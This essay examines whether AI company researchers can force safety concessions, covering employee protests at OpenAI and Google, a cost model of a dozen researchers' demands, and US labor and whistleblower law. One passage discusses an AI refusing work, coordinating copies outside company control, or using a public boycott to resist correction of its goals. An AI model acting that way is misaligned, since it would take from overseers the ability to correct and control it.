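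The staff also had money at stake, because the firing endangered a planned sale of OpenAI shares at an $86 billion valuation. An employee who stayed at a collapsing company might have lost more than one who left. Venture capitalists who had invested in OpenAI were exploring legal action against the board. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, apologized for his part in the firing and signed the letter. Toner has also said that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman, so some of the 747 may have signed for that reason.

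A venture capitalist writing for Brookings counts the episode as evidence that the people who build AI have more power than their chief executives. But these employees were trying to bring their chief executive back, and they were backed by a $25 billion offer from one of the world's richest companies.

Researchers who demanded a pause would be in nearly the opposite position, because a pause would probably lower the value of their own shares, and their executives and investors would oppose it. Microsoft would be very unlikely to offer billions of dollars to people who want to stop building AI. OpenAI's board also had to worry that the company would cease to exist, because almost all its employees were threatening to leave. A group of twelve would have been less than 2% of OpenAI's staff then and would be under 0.3% of its 4,500 employees now.

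One of the pressures on Microsoft could still help a dozen researchers. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new AI company or joining Google or Elon Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News. Managers who lose a top researcher also have to worry about what she will build elsewhere.

### Project Maven and the Google walkout

Google's employees won their best-known victory in 2018 without any offer like Microsoft's. In September 2017, the company had signed a contract to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage under a program called Project Maven. Employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology", Fortune (2018) reported. More than 4,000 eventually signed.

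At least a dozen people also resigned, according to Fortune (2018). On June 1, the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven". According to The Star (2018), one of the protesters emailed the signers that afternoon, writing "Today was big" and quoting Greene as saying Google would not pursue similar contracts.

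Alexander's figure of a dozen happens to match the number of people who resigned, but thousands also signed a petition, so it is hard to say how much the resignations achieved by themselves. Greene hadn't been on their side either, as she had been trying to win more government business.

It helped that the concession was cheap. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google executives had described Maven as a $9 million contract, although the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Even $250 million was less than 0.2% of the 2018 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google could also let the contract expire instead of breaking it.

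Google also risked losing bigger deals, such as JEDI, a planned Pentagon cloud computing system that BNN Bloomberg (2018) said would help "warfighters" make decisions faster. Google dropped out of the bidding in October. If employees caused that, they cost the company a chance at a contract worth as much as $10 billion, which would be the best evidence that staff can win an expensive concession. But Google also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it may have been giving up a contract it was unlikely to win.

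The following month, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Pichai had told staff that they would be supported if they took part, so joining was fairly safe. The protest helped end forced arbitration for full-time workers, as Belfield notes. Forced arbitration had required employees to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Google was much less willing to share control of the company, and the organizers didn't get the employee representative on the board that they had also asked for.

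In both cases, Google announced decisions that its employees had pushed it toward but kept the right to reverse them, which a union would not consider bargaining. When Google later dropped its post-Maven pledge not to work on weapons, its employees had no agreement they could enforce.

### Why the same methods stopped working

In 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government, according to Obsolete. Some had held sit-ins at company offices. Google and Amazon had signed the $1.2 billion cloud computing contract in 2021. The protesters wanted Google to drop it, but Google kept it.

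Whether or not the firings were lawful, Google lost little by them. The protesters were a tiny part of a huge workforce. No rival had promised to hire them all and buy their stock, and management firmly opposed them. The contract was also worth far more than the $9 million Google had first admitted to for Maven.

Companies also learned from 2018. In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) says employers now retaliate more often and sign contracts with clauses that prevent them from cancelling under pressure from workers. Abdalla searched decades of American newspaper coverage and found 153 actions by workers at Google and Microsoft, peaking in the late 2010s. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests such as petitions were the most common, at 22% each. Abdalla also thinks victories have become rarer, but the count can't establish that because it covers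 workers' actions, not their results, and newspapers may have lost interest in tech protests.

Google's 2026 Pentagon deal is a good comparison with Maven because the employer and the complaint were the same. The employees' letter against classified work grew from more than 600 signers to about a thousand after the deal. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google signed anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

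Google had a better excuse this time because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had also closed its internal social network and many of its internal mailing lists, which made it harder to organize. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues didn't know there was a deal to oppose.

OpenAI's employees did somewhat better over their own company's Pentagon contract. After staff protests, customer boycotts of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation, Altman apologized for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Nobody can separate the staff's influence from the customers'. The episode fits Belfield's 2020 suggestion that companies selling to the public are easier to influence because they care what consumers think.

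Ordinary tech workers had also become easier to replace by then. Until about 2022, an unhappy engineer could find another job within weeks, according to Jacobin. Then interest rates rose, companies began layoffs, and executives tired of their employees' politics cut the teams most associated with it, including AI ethics staff. Clarissa Redwine says organizing fell to perhaps its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025. Google fired the 50 protesters during that slump, when it was in a strong position against most of its staff, though top AI researchers were about to become more expensive than ever.

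### How scarce top researchers are

In 2020, Belfield cited reports that AI specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and that famous ones earned millions. By 2025 the largest pay packages had reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*. Companies have also spent billions hiring away the best people at start-ups without buying the start-ups.

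AI companies continued to hire away each other's researchers in 2026. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic in July. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder within a year to leave Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Weng was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps build better AI. Meta spent heavily on star researchers, but several soon left.

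A rival's offer can replace the pay and stock an individual researcher would lose by leaving, as Microsoft's did in 2023. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives now have to prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep their best people, which is close to what Alexander predicts.

But researchers leave so often, and for so many reasons, that managers may treat another resignation as routine. People who change jobs for money are also unlikely to risk their pay over safety. Dario Amodei has worried that some new recruits are joining Anthropic for the pay and not the mission, a source told Axios.

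High pay doesn't prove that a company would suffer badly without someone. A firm might offer a researcher $250 million partly to keep her away from a competitor. Her old employer loses her work but can spend her pay on a replacement. Better evidence comes from how companies fared after people left, and it is mixed.

Small companies seem the most vulnerable to departures. Several people left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in January 2026. Fortune (2026) explained that young AI companies can offer founding staff valuable shares but can't pay many employees as much cash as Google, Meta or OpenAI can. Losing a dozen top researchers might leave little of a company like that. Axios reports that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain, even at large companies.

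Large AI companies have usually recovered from losing prominent researchers. OpenAI lost Sutskever and Murati, who each founded a competitor, yet its valuation rose from about $86 billion in late 2023 to $852 billion in 2026. Google DeepMind reported in October, three months after Shazeer and Jumper left, that its internal measure of AI capabilities was still rising at a steady rate. Three months is too soon to see the full effect, since much of the work on its latest models was probably done before they left.

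The closest precedent for Alexander's dozen is the group that left OpenAI with Amodei around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. OpenAI managed well enough without them to release ChatGPT two years later. But Anthropic was worth $965 billion by September 2026 and is now OpenAI's main rival. An executive who remembers this might be very keen to negotiate with the next dozen. However, the people who left got their way by starting their own company, and OpenAI kept racing to develop AI.

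Researchers who would rather stay could strike instead, but it is hard to disrupt a software business by striking. The New York Times' technology workers struck on Election Day in 2024, when readers most needed the site, but did not disrupt operations, according to Jacobin. Sofia Liguori, who left DeepMind over its military contracts, thinks AI companies would be more vulnerable. She told Steinhorn that systems such as Gemini and Claude "need continuous maintenance" and that their makers can't risk strikes.

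She may be right about the engineers who keep a chatbot running. But if the researchers who design training methods strike, customers can go on using the current model. The strike hurts the company later, when its next model is late and a competitor releases one on time.

### An illustration of what twelve people could win

In the earlier example of the dozen researchers, which uses invented figures, refusing their demand gives the company a one in four chance of losing $2 billion. The expected cost of refusing is therefore $500 million, so the company should agree to any demand that costs less.

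The $2 billion isn't absurd. Twelve packages like the one Meta reportedly offered would cost $3 billion over four years.

Suppose every week of delay to the next model costs the company $100 million in lost sales. For comparison, OpenAI's revenue in 2026 is about $50 billion, or roughly $1 billion a week. A three-week outside safety review with $20 million in fees would then cost $320 million in total, and a six-month halt (26 weeks) would cost $2.6 billion.

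| Demand | Cost of agreeing | Expected cost of refusing | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside safety review | $320 million | $500 million | Agrees |
| Six-month halt, alone | $2.6 billion | $500 million | Refuses |
| Six-month halt, if rivals halt too | $390 million | $500 million | Agrees |

The twelve researchers can get the company to agree to the review but not to the halt. The company would refuse the halt even if it were certain that all twelve would leave, because halting would cost $2.6 billion and losing them would cost $2 billion. If every additional researcher were as valuable as each of the first twelve, the group would need 16 members who were certain to leave, or 63 if the chance of their leaving stayed at one in four.

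Halting alone might cost a company even more than this, because customers who switch to a rival during those six months may not return. AI executives increasingly describe a race that they can't safely slow on their own, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The last row shows the case where the main rivals stop at the same time, which reduces the cost of each week to $15 million. The same twelve people could then win the halt. This makes a conditional pledge across several companies attractive, though the twelve would need allies at all of them.

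Managers could also offer each of the twelve a $20 million bonus to stay, an option the table leaves out. The total, $240 million, would be cheaper than the review, so a sensible company would probably try this first. The researchers would get their review only if enough of them turned down the money, and agreeing to do so before the company made an offer would help.

The managers would also wonder what the group would want next. If they expect the review to lead to four more demands of the same size, agreeing could cost $1.6 billion, and they should refuse. The researchers could make it easier to agree by promising to make no more demands for a year.

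The concessions that OpenAI's employees say they helped to win in 2026 look more like the review than the halt. Besides Brockman's canceled donation, OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California on independent auditing, Curi reported. Supporting an auditing bill is a fairly small concession for a company, especially if its competitors would have to follow the same law. Curi also describes policymakers in Washington who are frustrated that AI companies keep changing their positions, and one source there said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. The staff therefore seem to have real influence, but none of these changes required the company to stop training a model.

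### Whether AI will end the scarcity

Researchers can force a company to bargain only while it still needs them. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. But a rise that large in six months suggests that researchers who plan to bargain next year may have less leverage by then.

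Google DeepMind's figures are more reassuring for its staff. The technology news site Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). DeepMind also found no significant speed-up in its overall AI progress.

Anthropic's figure is the share of research and development work that AI led, and DeepMind's is the share of code changes in which a person was still involved, so both can be true. Neither measures how hard it would be to replace a company's twelve best people. The person steering a code change might be a junior engineer, whereas a top researcher is paid to decide which experiments are worth running.

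Automation could give top researchers more bargaining power for a while. If AI handles the routine work, one person with good ideas can direct work that used to take a team of 30, so losing that person costs the company more. In the example, the cost of losing the twelve might rise from $2 billion to $3 billion. Later, when AI can also choose good experiments, it might fall to $1 billion. At the same one in four chance of losing them, refusing would then cost the company an expected $250 million, so it would no longer agree even to the $320 million review.

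Garrison Lovely had this later stage in mind when he warned in Obsolete that AI workers' power is near its peak. In May, some people expected companies to fully automate AI research within the year. Lovely thought it would take longer, but he still wanted workers to decide soon how to use their leverage.

He also argues that open letters and protests have stopped working, and that workers need to "make capitulation cost more than resistance". The record at Google mostly supports him, as does the example, in which the company agrees only when refusing would hurt it more. He answers the objection that a rival will take any contract Google gives up by saying that the rival's employees also have leverage, and that one successful refusal can encourage others. That was harder to believe after Palantir took over the Maven contract.

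The argument for organizing soon is persuasive even if nobody knows when researchers will lose their bargaining power. Axios reports that some researchers already think their expertise will soon stop earning a premium, and DeepMind's organizers gave the same reason for seeking a union now. But a researcher who believes this may also decide to earn as much as possible first. A financial adviser to newly rich tech workers told Axios that clients often ask what they would do if their lucrative careers changed. People worried about future income are less likely to give up stock over a safety review.

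If AI systems take over the work, they might in principle take over the bargaining too. Peter McCluskey considers this in *Should You Honor an AI's Picket Line?*, a June 2026 post on Bayesian Investor. He takes the OpenAI letter as a sign that employees can have significant influence over management, and asks whether AIs that are just as important to a company would have similar influence.

He thinks they would find it much harder. If a model refused to work, the company could restore an earlier copy from a backup, and the model would have to persuade that copy to join the strike. Separate copies also have no reliable way to communicate outside the company's control, and they can do little to make sure their goals last. In McCluskey's most realistic scenario for the following year, an AI persuades well-known bloggers to announce that someone at the company lied to it and to call for a boycott.

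Alexander isn't sure whether people should honor such a boycott. It might push a reckless chief executive toward a more responsible policy, but an AI could also use it to resist having its goals corrected. He expects companies would respond to the first boycott by training their models to be more subservient.

If McCluskey is right, management would gain most of the power that researchers lose. Today, if a company's twelve best researchers walk out, it has to find other people to do their work, and those people can refuse. A company with good enough AI could assign the work to more copies of its model, which would probably have no practical way to join the walkout.

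## What United States labor law protects

The National Labor Relations Act matters most to the employees an AI company could easily replace. Congress passed it with disputes over wages and hours in mind, and there seems to be no decided case about employees who fear that their employer's product will kill everyone. Lawyers would therefore have to argue by analogy from cases about cold machine shops, nursing homes and television stations.

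### The right to act together

Section 7 of the act gives employees the right to join unions, bargain collectively and take part in "other concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection". An employer that interferes with those rights commits an unfair labor practice under Section 8(a)(1). Both sections also apply to workplaces without a union, as the full text in the NLRB's *National Labor Relations Act* shows.

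The leading case is *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co.* (1962). On a freezing morning in January 1959, the furnace that heated a Baltimore machine shop was broken, and the foreman remarked that if the men had any guts they would go home. Seven of the eight machinists on the shift did, and the company fired them that morning. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the NLRB's order to reinstate them with back pay. The men had no union and had made no specific demand before they left, but the Court thought they had spoken for themselves as best they could. The law protected them even though they had broken a company rule against leaving without permission.

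The company was already trying to fix the furnace when the workers walked out, but the Court also held that the reasonableness of their decision was irrelevant to whether a labor dispute existed. Employees worried about AI safety therefore wouldn't have to convince a judge that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, but they would have to show that their dispute with the company was about their employment, which may be harder.

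The NLRB has long treated an attempt to start group action as concerted activity, so an engineer who asks a colleague to sign a letter about their workload is still protected if the colleague says no. It is probably safer for her to ask in person or on her own phone, because the NLRB ruled in 2019 that employers can generally keep staff from using company email for such requests if they don't single out union messages.

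### Which researchers fall outside the act

The act excludes supervisors and defines the term broadly. The definition lists 12 powers, including hiring, firing, promoting, rewarding, disciplining and assigning work to others. Someone who has any one of these powers, or can effectively recommend using it, is a supervisor if using it requires independent judgment. A company can usually fire a supervisor for joining a protest, even if the act would protect her staff for holding the same protest without her.

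The Supreme Court has also excluded managerial employees from the protection of the National Labor Relations Act. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), it defined them as people who formulate and carry out their employer's policies, even if their work doesn't involve labor relations. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), it applied the exclusion to Yeshiva's professors because they effectively decided what the university taught, how it graded and whom it admitted.

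Researchers who design experiments also use a lot of judgment, but that alone doesn't make them managers. The act expressly covers professional employees, whose work requires advanced knowledge and the consistent use of discretion. The *Yeshiva* opinion noted that the NLRB had treated architects and engineers who led project teams as employees, even though they planned the work and evaluated their teammates. A research scientist who runs a project but doesn't decide anyone's pay or job is in a similar position.

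A team lead who hires people and sets their bonuses is very likely a supervisor. A researcher on the committee that decides whether a model is safe to release may be a managerial employee, at least if executives usually follow the committee's advice. This is a problem for Alexander's dozen top researchers, because the more say they already have over safety, the less the law protects them when they ask for more. Coverage depends on what people actually do, not on their job titles, so a title alone doesn't show whether someone like Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, is covered.

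Independent contractors are also excluded. Employees of a contracting firm are covered, which is how contract workers at Google were able to unionize. People on work visas are covered too, but the law offers little protection for the visa itself. An H-1B worker who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, far less time than an NLRB case takes.

### Whether catastrophic risk is a working condition

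Labor law can protect employees' advocacy on issues beyond their own workplace. In *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), workers at a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a union newsletter in nonworking areas of the plant. The newsletter urged workers to oppose adding an anti-union law to the state constitution. It also criticized President Nixon's veto of a minimum wage increase, although the plant's workers all earned more than the minimum. The company objected that this was politics. The Supreme Court ruled for the workers because employees can seek to improve their position through legislators as well as through their own employer.

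A joint letter asking Congress to regulate AI could therefore be protected, if it is about the signers' interests as employees. But the Court said the link to those interests can become too "attenuated", and it left the NLRB to decide when. In a footnote, it suggested that economic pressure may be less protected when the employer has no control over the issue. So a letter asking the government for an international pause is more likely to be protected than a strike for one.

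A demand that the company itself slow down raises the question more directly. The researchers could argue that AI might kill them, but it would kill everyone else too, and an employer would say that they had complained as members of the public. Their arguments about the work are stronger. Racing a competitor may mean 80-hour weeks. Managers may tell a test engineer to approve results she hasn't had time to check, then blame her if the model does something terrible. Researchers who build a system that may replace them also have an interest in how fast it arrives.

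In 2004, the NLRB ruled that two nurses at a nursing home in Orchard Park, New York, were not protected when they called a state hotline to report excessive heat in the building. It found that they had acted out of concern for the residents, not about their own working conditions. The Baltimore machinists had also complained about the temperature of a building, but they were cold themselves. A researcher who worries only about the public seems closer to the nurses and may not be protected either.

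Raising concerns about working conditions alongside objections to company policy should help employees gain legal protection, if both concerns are sincere. Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, who had organized against Amazon's climate policies, also spoke up about conditions in its warehouses early in the pandemic. Amazon fired them in April 2020. NLRB staff found merit in their complaint, but the company settled in 2021, so there was no ruling on whether the law would have protected their climate activism alone.

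The Supreme Court has also limited legal protection for employees who attack what their employer sells. In 1949, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, picketed for weeks in a dispute over how the company could fire people, and the company kept paying them. Some of them then distributed 5,000 handbills asking whether the station considered Charlotte "a second-class city", since it showed only filmed programs and no local sports. The handbills didn't mention the union or the dispute, and the company fired ten technicians. The NLRB refused to reinstate the nine who had sponsored or distributed the handbills, and the Court upheld that decision in *National Labor Relations Board v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), usually called *Jefferson Standard*.

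The NLRB held it against the technicians that they had presented themselves as experts speaking "in the interest of consumers and the public at large". That description also fits AI researchers who publicly warn about their employer's model. They would be safer if they also explained in the warning how the problem affects their own jobs and what they are asking the company to change.

Workers who criticize their employer's product may not be protected even if they mention a labor dispute. As part of a campaign for paid sick leave, workers at a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise in Minneapolis put up posters that mentioned the dispute and suggested that customers might get a sandwich made by someone sick. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the franchise could fire them for disloyalty. An AI company employee's complaint that "we don't have time to test this model properly" would be very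 similar to those posters.

### What a company must bargain over

Staff may not need the support of a majority of the whole company to win a union election, because the NLRB can certify a union for a single department if it is an appropriate bargaining unit. In a pretraining team of 40, for example, 21 votes would always be enough. But the NLRB can't let the extent of existing support control its choice of unit, so organizers can't define one just by who already supports them. Professional employees also get their own vote on whether to share a unit with nonprofessional staff.

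The company must then negotiate in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", though it doesn't have to make any concession. In *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), the Supreme Court distinguished these mandatory subjects from other lawful subjects, which either side can raise but neither can insist on to the point of deadlock. If a pause in training isn't a mandatory subject, the union can ask for one, but the company can refuse to discuss it, and the union can't hold up the rest of the contract over it.

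The most important case about business decisions is *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981). A cleaning company that was losing money on a contract with a Brooklyn nursing home ended the contract and dismissed about 35 workers, who had just voted for a union, without bargaining over the decision. The Supreme Court ruled that the company had to bargain over the effects of closing the operation but not over whether to close it. The Court wrote that Congress had not expected a union to become "an equal partner in the running of the business enterprise". Under the ruling, when a management decision substantially affects whether people have jobs, the employer must bargain over it only if the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business.

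The Court gave advertising, financing and "product type and design" as examples of decisions with only an indirect effect on employment. Training a new model is surely a decision about product design. If ending 35 people's jobs wasn't a mandatory subject of bargaining, starting a training run probably isn't either, unless the run itself directly changes the staff's work. In *Otis Elevator* (1984), the NLRB did not require the company to bargain over moving its research and development work. Larson (2017) notes that the Board's members couldn't agree on a test. Two would have required bargaining only if the decision depended on labor costs, and a third asked whether the union controlled a significant factor in it. A union would struggle to show that a company had to bargain over a safety pause under either test.

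A union at an AI company might not be able to force a discussion of whether to build a superintelligence, but it would have a much better chance of forcing one about the effects of a training run. It could insist on negotiating over hours during the run, who has to be on call, and what happens to people whose jobs the new model takes over. It could also demand rules on discipline, such as a ban on punishing anyone who refuses to approve an unfinished safety test. The list of mandatory subjects can be surprisingly long. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that Ford had to bargain over the prices in its factory cafeterias and vending machines, so a union at an AI company might be able to force bargaining over lunch prices too.

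A company can still choose to negotiate over a training run and put any promise it makes in the union contract, where it would be enforceable. But the law wouldn't require the company to discuss the training run, so the researchers would have to rely on their bargaining power to get such a promise.

### Strikes and permanent replacements

Employers can't legally fire workers for a lawful strike, but they can usually hire permanent replacements. Alexander's essay is therefore only partly right to treat replacing striking baristas as illegal.

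The rule comes from a 1935 strike at Mackay Radio, a telegraph company in San Francisco. The company brought in staff from other cities and promised 11 of them that they could stay. The strike soon failed, and five of the newcomers stayed. The company took most of the strikers back but kept out five who had been prominent in the union. The Supreme Court ruled in 1938 that the company could keep the replacements but couldn't use union activity to decide which strikers to leave out. The five strikers got their jobs back, with back pay.

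Whether a company can permanently replace strikers now depends on why they strike. Under the rules described in the NLRB's *The Right to Strike*, it can permanently replace economic strikers, who want higher pay or better conditions. Employees who strike over an unfair labor practice, such as the illegal firing of an organizer, are entitled to their old jobs even if the company has to dismiss their replacements. Starbucks baristas described the strike they began in November 2025 as an unfair labor practice strike. If they were right, Alexander's remark would be correct for them.

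According to the NLRB, economic strikers who have been replaced have a right to be recalled when suitable jobs open up, provided they offer to return without conditions and haven't found equivalent work. The company also can't hire permanent replacements to punish people for striking. Kaltenbach, a lawyer who represents unions, still thinks the right to strike remains largely an illusion for most workers, as he writes in *When It Comes to Economic Strikes*. FindLaw's *Striker Replacements*, which gives a management-side view, says companies rarely use permanent replacements because of the practical difficulties, including the risk that an economic strike becomes one over unfair labor practices.

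### Refusing only some of the work

The law gives less protection to an employee who comes to work and refuses only the tasks she thinks are dangerous than to one who refuses to work at all, even though the first may feel she is being moderate. Landry (2016), in *Fair Responses to Unfair Labor Practices*, explains that the NLRB and the courts protect full strikes but not partial or intermittent ones. The usual reasoning is that employees can't keep drawing pay while choosing which parts of the job to do.

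A researcher who refuses capabilities work until she is fired, doing only safety projects against her manager's instructions, is probably on a partial strike, and the company can fire her for it. If 30 people do this together, they have more bargaining power but no better legal claim. The conditional pledge proposed on LessWrong would let signers either walk out or come in and do only safety work, and those options carry very different risks under US law. Striking every Friday is also unprotected if it is part of a plan to stop, return and stop again. Occupying the workplace is unprotected too, and some of the employees Google fired in 2024 had done that.

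Section 502, in the U.S. Code's *Labor-Management Relations* chapter, might also help. Under it, a walkout doesn't count as a strike if employees leave in good faith because their workplace is "abnormally dangerous". The NLRB's example is defective ventilation in a spray-painting shop. The Supreme Court ruled in *Gateway Coal* (1974) that employees who rely on the section need objective evidence of the danger, not just an honest belief. The section mainly helps workers whose union contract bans strikes.

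A model that might one day escape human control isn't an abnormal danger at the place of employment in any ordinary sense, because the researchers would be no safer at home. Section 502 might apply if a company asked staff to handle dangerous pathogens in a laboratory to test what its model could do. Employees without a no-strike clause rarely need the section. Worksafe notes in its guidance on hazardous work that people who refuse together can be protected even if they can't prove the hazard.

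### Organizing across companies

Employees of different AI companies can support one another, since the act's definition of an employee isn't limited to one employer. But the act prohibits secondary boycotts, in which a union strikes against one company to make it stop doing business with another, and people who join an unlawful strike can be fired. For example, Google supplies computing power to Anthropic. Google's employees could strike over their own working conditions on the same day as Anthropic's, but a union couldn't call a strike to make Google withhold chips from Anthropic until Anthropic paused. Section 8(e) would generally void a contract in which Google promised the union to withhold them.

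These limits might apply to an informal group too. The act defines a labor organization as any organization in which employees participate and that exists at least partly to deal with employers about matters such as grievances, pay or working conditions. The Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff could meet that definition if it negotiated for its members, even if it never called itself a union.

The same definition restricts what companies can set up. Section 8(a)(2) bars an employer from dominating or financially supporting a labor organization, and in *Electromation* (1992) the NLRB applied it against committees that a company had created to discuss matters such as attendance and pay with employees. An AI company that appointed ten employees to a "staff safety council" and used it to settle complaints about workload could violate the same rule. If the council discussed only the model's behavior,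 the company could argue that the model's behavior isn't a condition of work. A council with real authority to stop a training run would probably be lawful, because it would make decisions for management instead of bargaining with it, but its members might then count as managerial employees and lose their protection.

Antitrust law is a further risk because it normally forbids competitors to agree to restrict their output, though workers have an exemption. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, "the labor of a human being is not a commodity or article of commerce", and later laws and cases let unions coordinate strikes across an industry. The exemption generally protects a union that pursues its members' own interests and doesn't combine with businesses. In *Allen Bradley v. Local 3* (1945), a New York electrical workers' union lost the exemption because it had joined with manufacturers and contractors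 to keep out competing products.

Researchers at three companies who pledge to stop work together can therefore reasonably claim the antitrust exemption, at least if the pledge concerns their conditions of employment. An agreement among the three companies to delay their models is much less likely to qualify, and using a union to pass messages between them wouldn't by itself make it lawful. This matters because the easiest halt for a dozen researchers to win would be one that depends on rivals halting too. They could press each company separately, but anyone who helped the companies reach a joint deal would need good antitrust advice and perhaps the government's permission.

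### A test case: twelve researchers stay home

Twelve researchers at a non-union AI company email their chief executive on Monday. They ask the company to delay its next training run until an outside organization has reviewed the safety tests. The company refuses on Wednesday, and on Thursday all twelve stay home.

The company's lawyers would first check what jobs the twelve employees hold. Suppose two of them hire people and set pay, and a third sits on the committee that approves new models. The company can argue that the first two are supervisors and the third is a managerial employee. If it is right, the law doesn't protect them, and the company can fire all three. It may choose not to, since they may well be the three it would least like to lose.

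The other nine clearly acted together, and it doesn't count against them that their request was unusual or that a review might be unnecessary. Much depends on what their email says. If they mention only the survival of humanity, the company can cite the case of the nurses in Orchard Park. If they instead explain that they have been working 80-hour weeks, that managers want them to approve tests they haven't finished, and that a review would give them time to do the job properly, the email reads much more like an ordinary complaint about working conditions. The NLRB would also look at what they told one another beforehand, so they couldn't safely invent the complaint about hours.

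They sent the email privately, which avoids most of the disloyalty problem. If they also posted online that the company's current model was unsafe to use, their case would be closer to that of the technicians in Charlotte. Publishing confidential test results could by itself get them fired.

Staying home is a full strike, and they have no contract that forbids it. They shouldn't answer emails on Thursday about projects they like, because that would make the strike look partial. Strikers can also lose protection if they don't take reasonable precautions against sudden, serious damage to their employer's property. In *Glacier Northwest* (2023), the Supreme Court let a concrete company sue a union whose drivers had walked out with wet concrete in their trucks. If one of the twelve is monitoring an expensive computing job, she should hand it over or shut it down safely before she leaves.

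The employees are striking against their own employer over its own conduct, so the strike isn't a secondary boycott. Because they all work for one company, it also raises hardly any antitrust issue.

| What the nine covered researchers do | Whether the company can fire them for it |
|---|---|
| Stay home over workload and unfinished tests | No, but it can permanently replace them |
| Stay home only to protect the public | Quite possibly |
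| Stay home because the company illegally fired a colleague for organizing | No, and it can't permanently replace them |
| Come in but refuse to work on the training run | Probably |
| Stay home every Friday until the company agrees | Probably |

The law doesn't require the company to commission the review in any of these cases. The researchers aren't a certified union, so the company doesn't have to bargain with them. If it fires them illegally, they can't sue under the act themselves. They have six months to file a charge with the NLRB, whose general counsel decides whether to prosecute. If the general counsel does, the case goes to a hearing, then to the NLRB's members for a decision, and perhaps to federal court on appeal.

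Winning a case may not be worth much to a famous researcher who has been fired. The usual remedy is reinstatement and back pay, minus whatever the person has earned elsewhere. The following examples exclude stock and assume the case takes two years. A researcher on $1 million a year who joins a rival at the same salary after two months is owed about $167,000. A test engineer on $150,000 who is out of work for a year and then takes a job at $120,000 is owed $180,000, which is more than a year's pay. Either amount is small for the company, so it is unlikely to deter the company if it really wants the training run to start on time.

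### The NLRB in late 2026

These rights also depend on the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which couldn't decide cases for much of 2025. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. President Trump fired one member, Gwynne Wilcox, in January 2025, which left two, and the quorum didn't return until January 7, 2026. Regional offices can run union elections without a quorum, but a company that breaks the law can delay the consequences by appealing to a board that can't rule.

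In August the Senate confirmed a third Republican, James Macy, to the NLRB and reconfirmed its only Democrat, David Prouty. Harrison (2026) reports in *Republicans install anti-worker majority on NLRB*, published in the left-wing People's World, that this gave Republicans the three votes the board requires to overturn its own precedents. The labor lawyer Matt Bruenig had counted 28 rulings that the Republican members had flagged for reconsideration. Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* also predicted that they would start reconsidering many union-friendly decisions from the Biden years.

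Several of those rulings matter to AI staff. *Cemex* lets the NLRB order a company to bargain if most of its employees support a union and the company breaks the law while refusing to recognize it. Another ruling effectively bans mandatory anti-union meetings. *McLaren Macomb* bars employers from offering severance agreements with overly broad confidentiality or nondisparagement clauses. It could help someone like Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to promise not to criticize OpenAI when he left the company, but it doesn't cover most supervisors.

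The 1935 act lets the president remove board members only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended such protections, according to Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026). With four members in office, the president would have to remove two to end the quorum again. The agency is also short of money and has a large backlog. In the autumn it closed its Memphis office to cut costs, according to Law360's *NLRB Closes Memphis Subregional Office*.

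So this is a poor time to ask the NLRB to decide for the first time that catastrophic AI risk is a working condition. A Republican majority that wants to narrow employees' rights might rule that it isn't, and that precedent would then apply to other AI workers. Organizers would do better to bring a case about hours, pay or a fired colleague, though even a strong case could take years.

### What whistleblower laws add

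The National Labor Relations Act protects people who act together over their work. Whistleblower laws can protect someone who acts alone to report a danger to the public, so they cover some of what that law leaves out.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, was written for frontier AI companies. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a frontier model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of harm, such as help with biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control.

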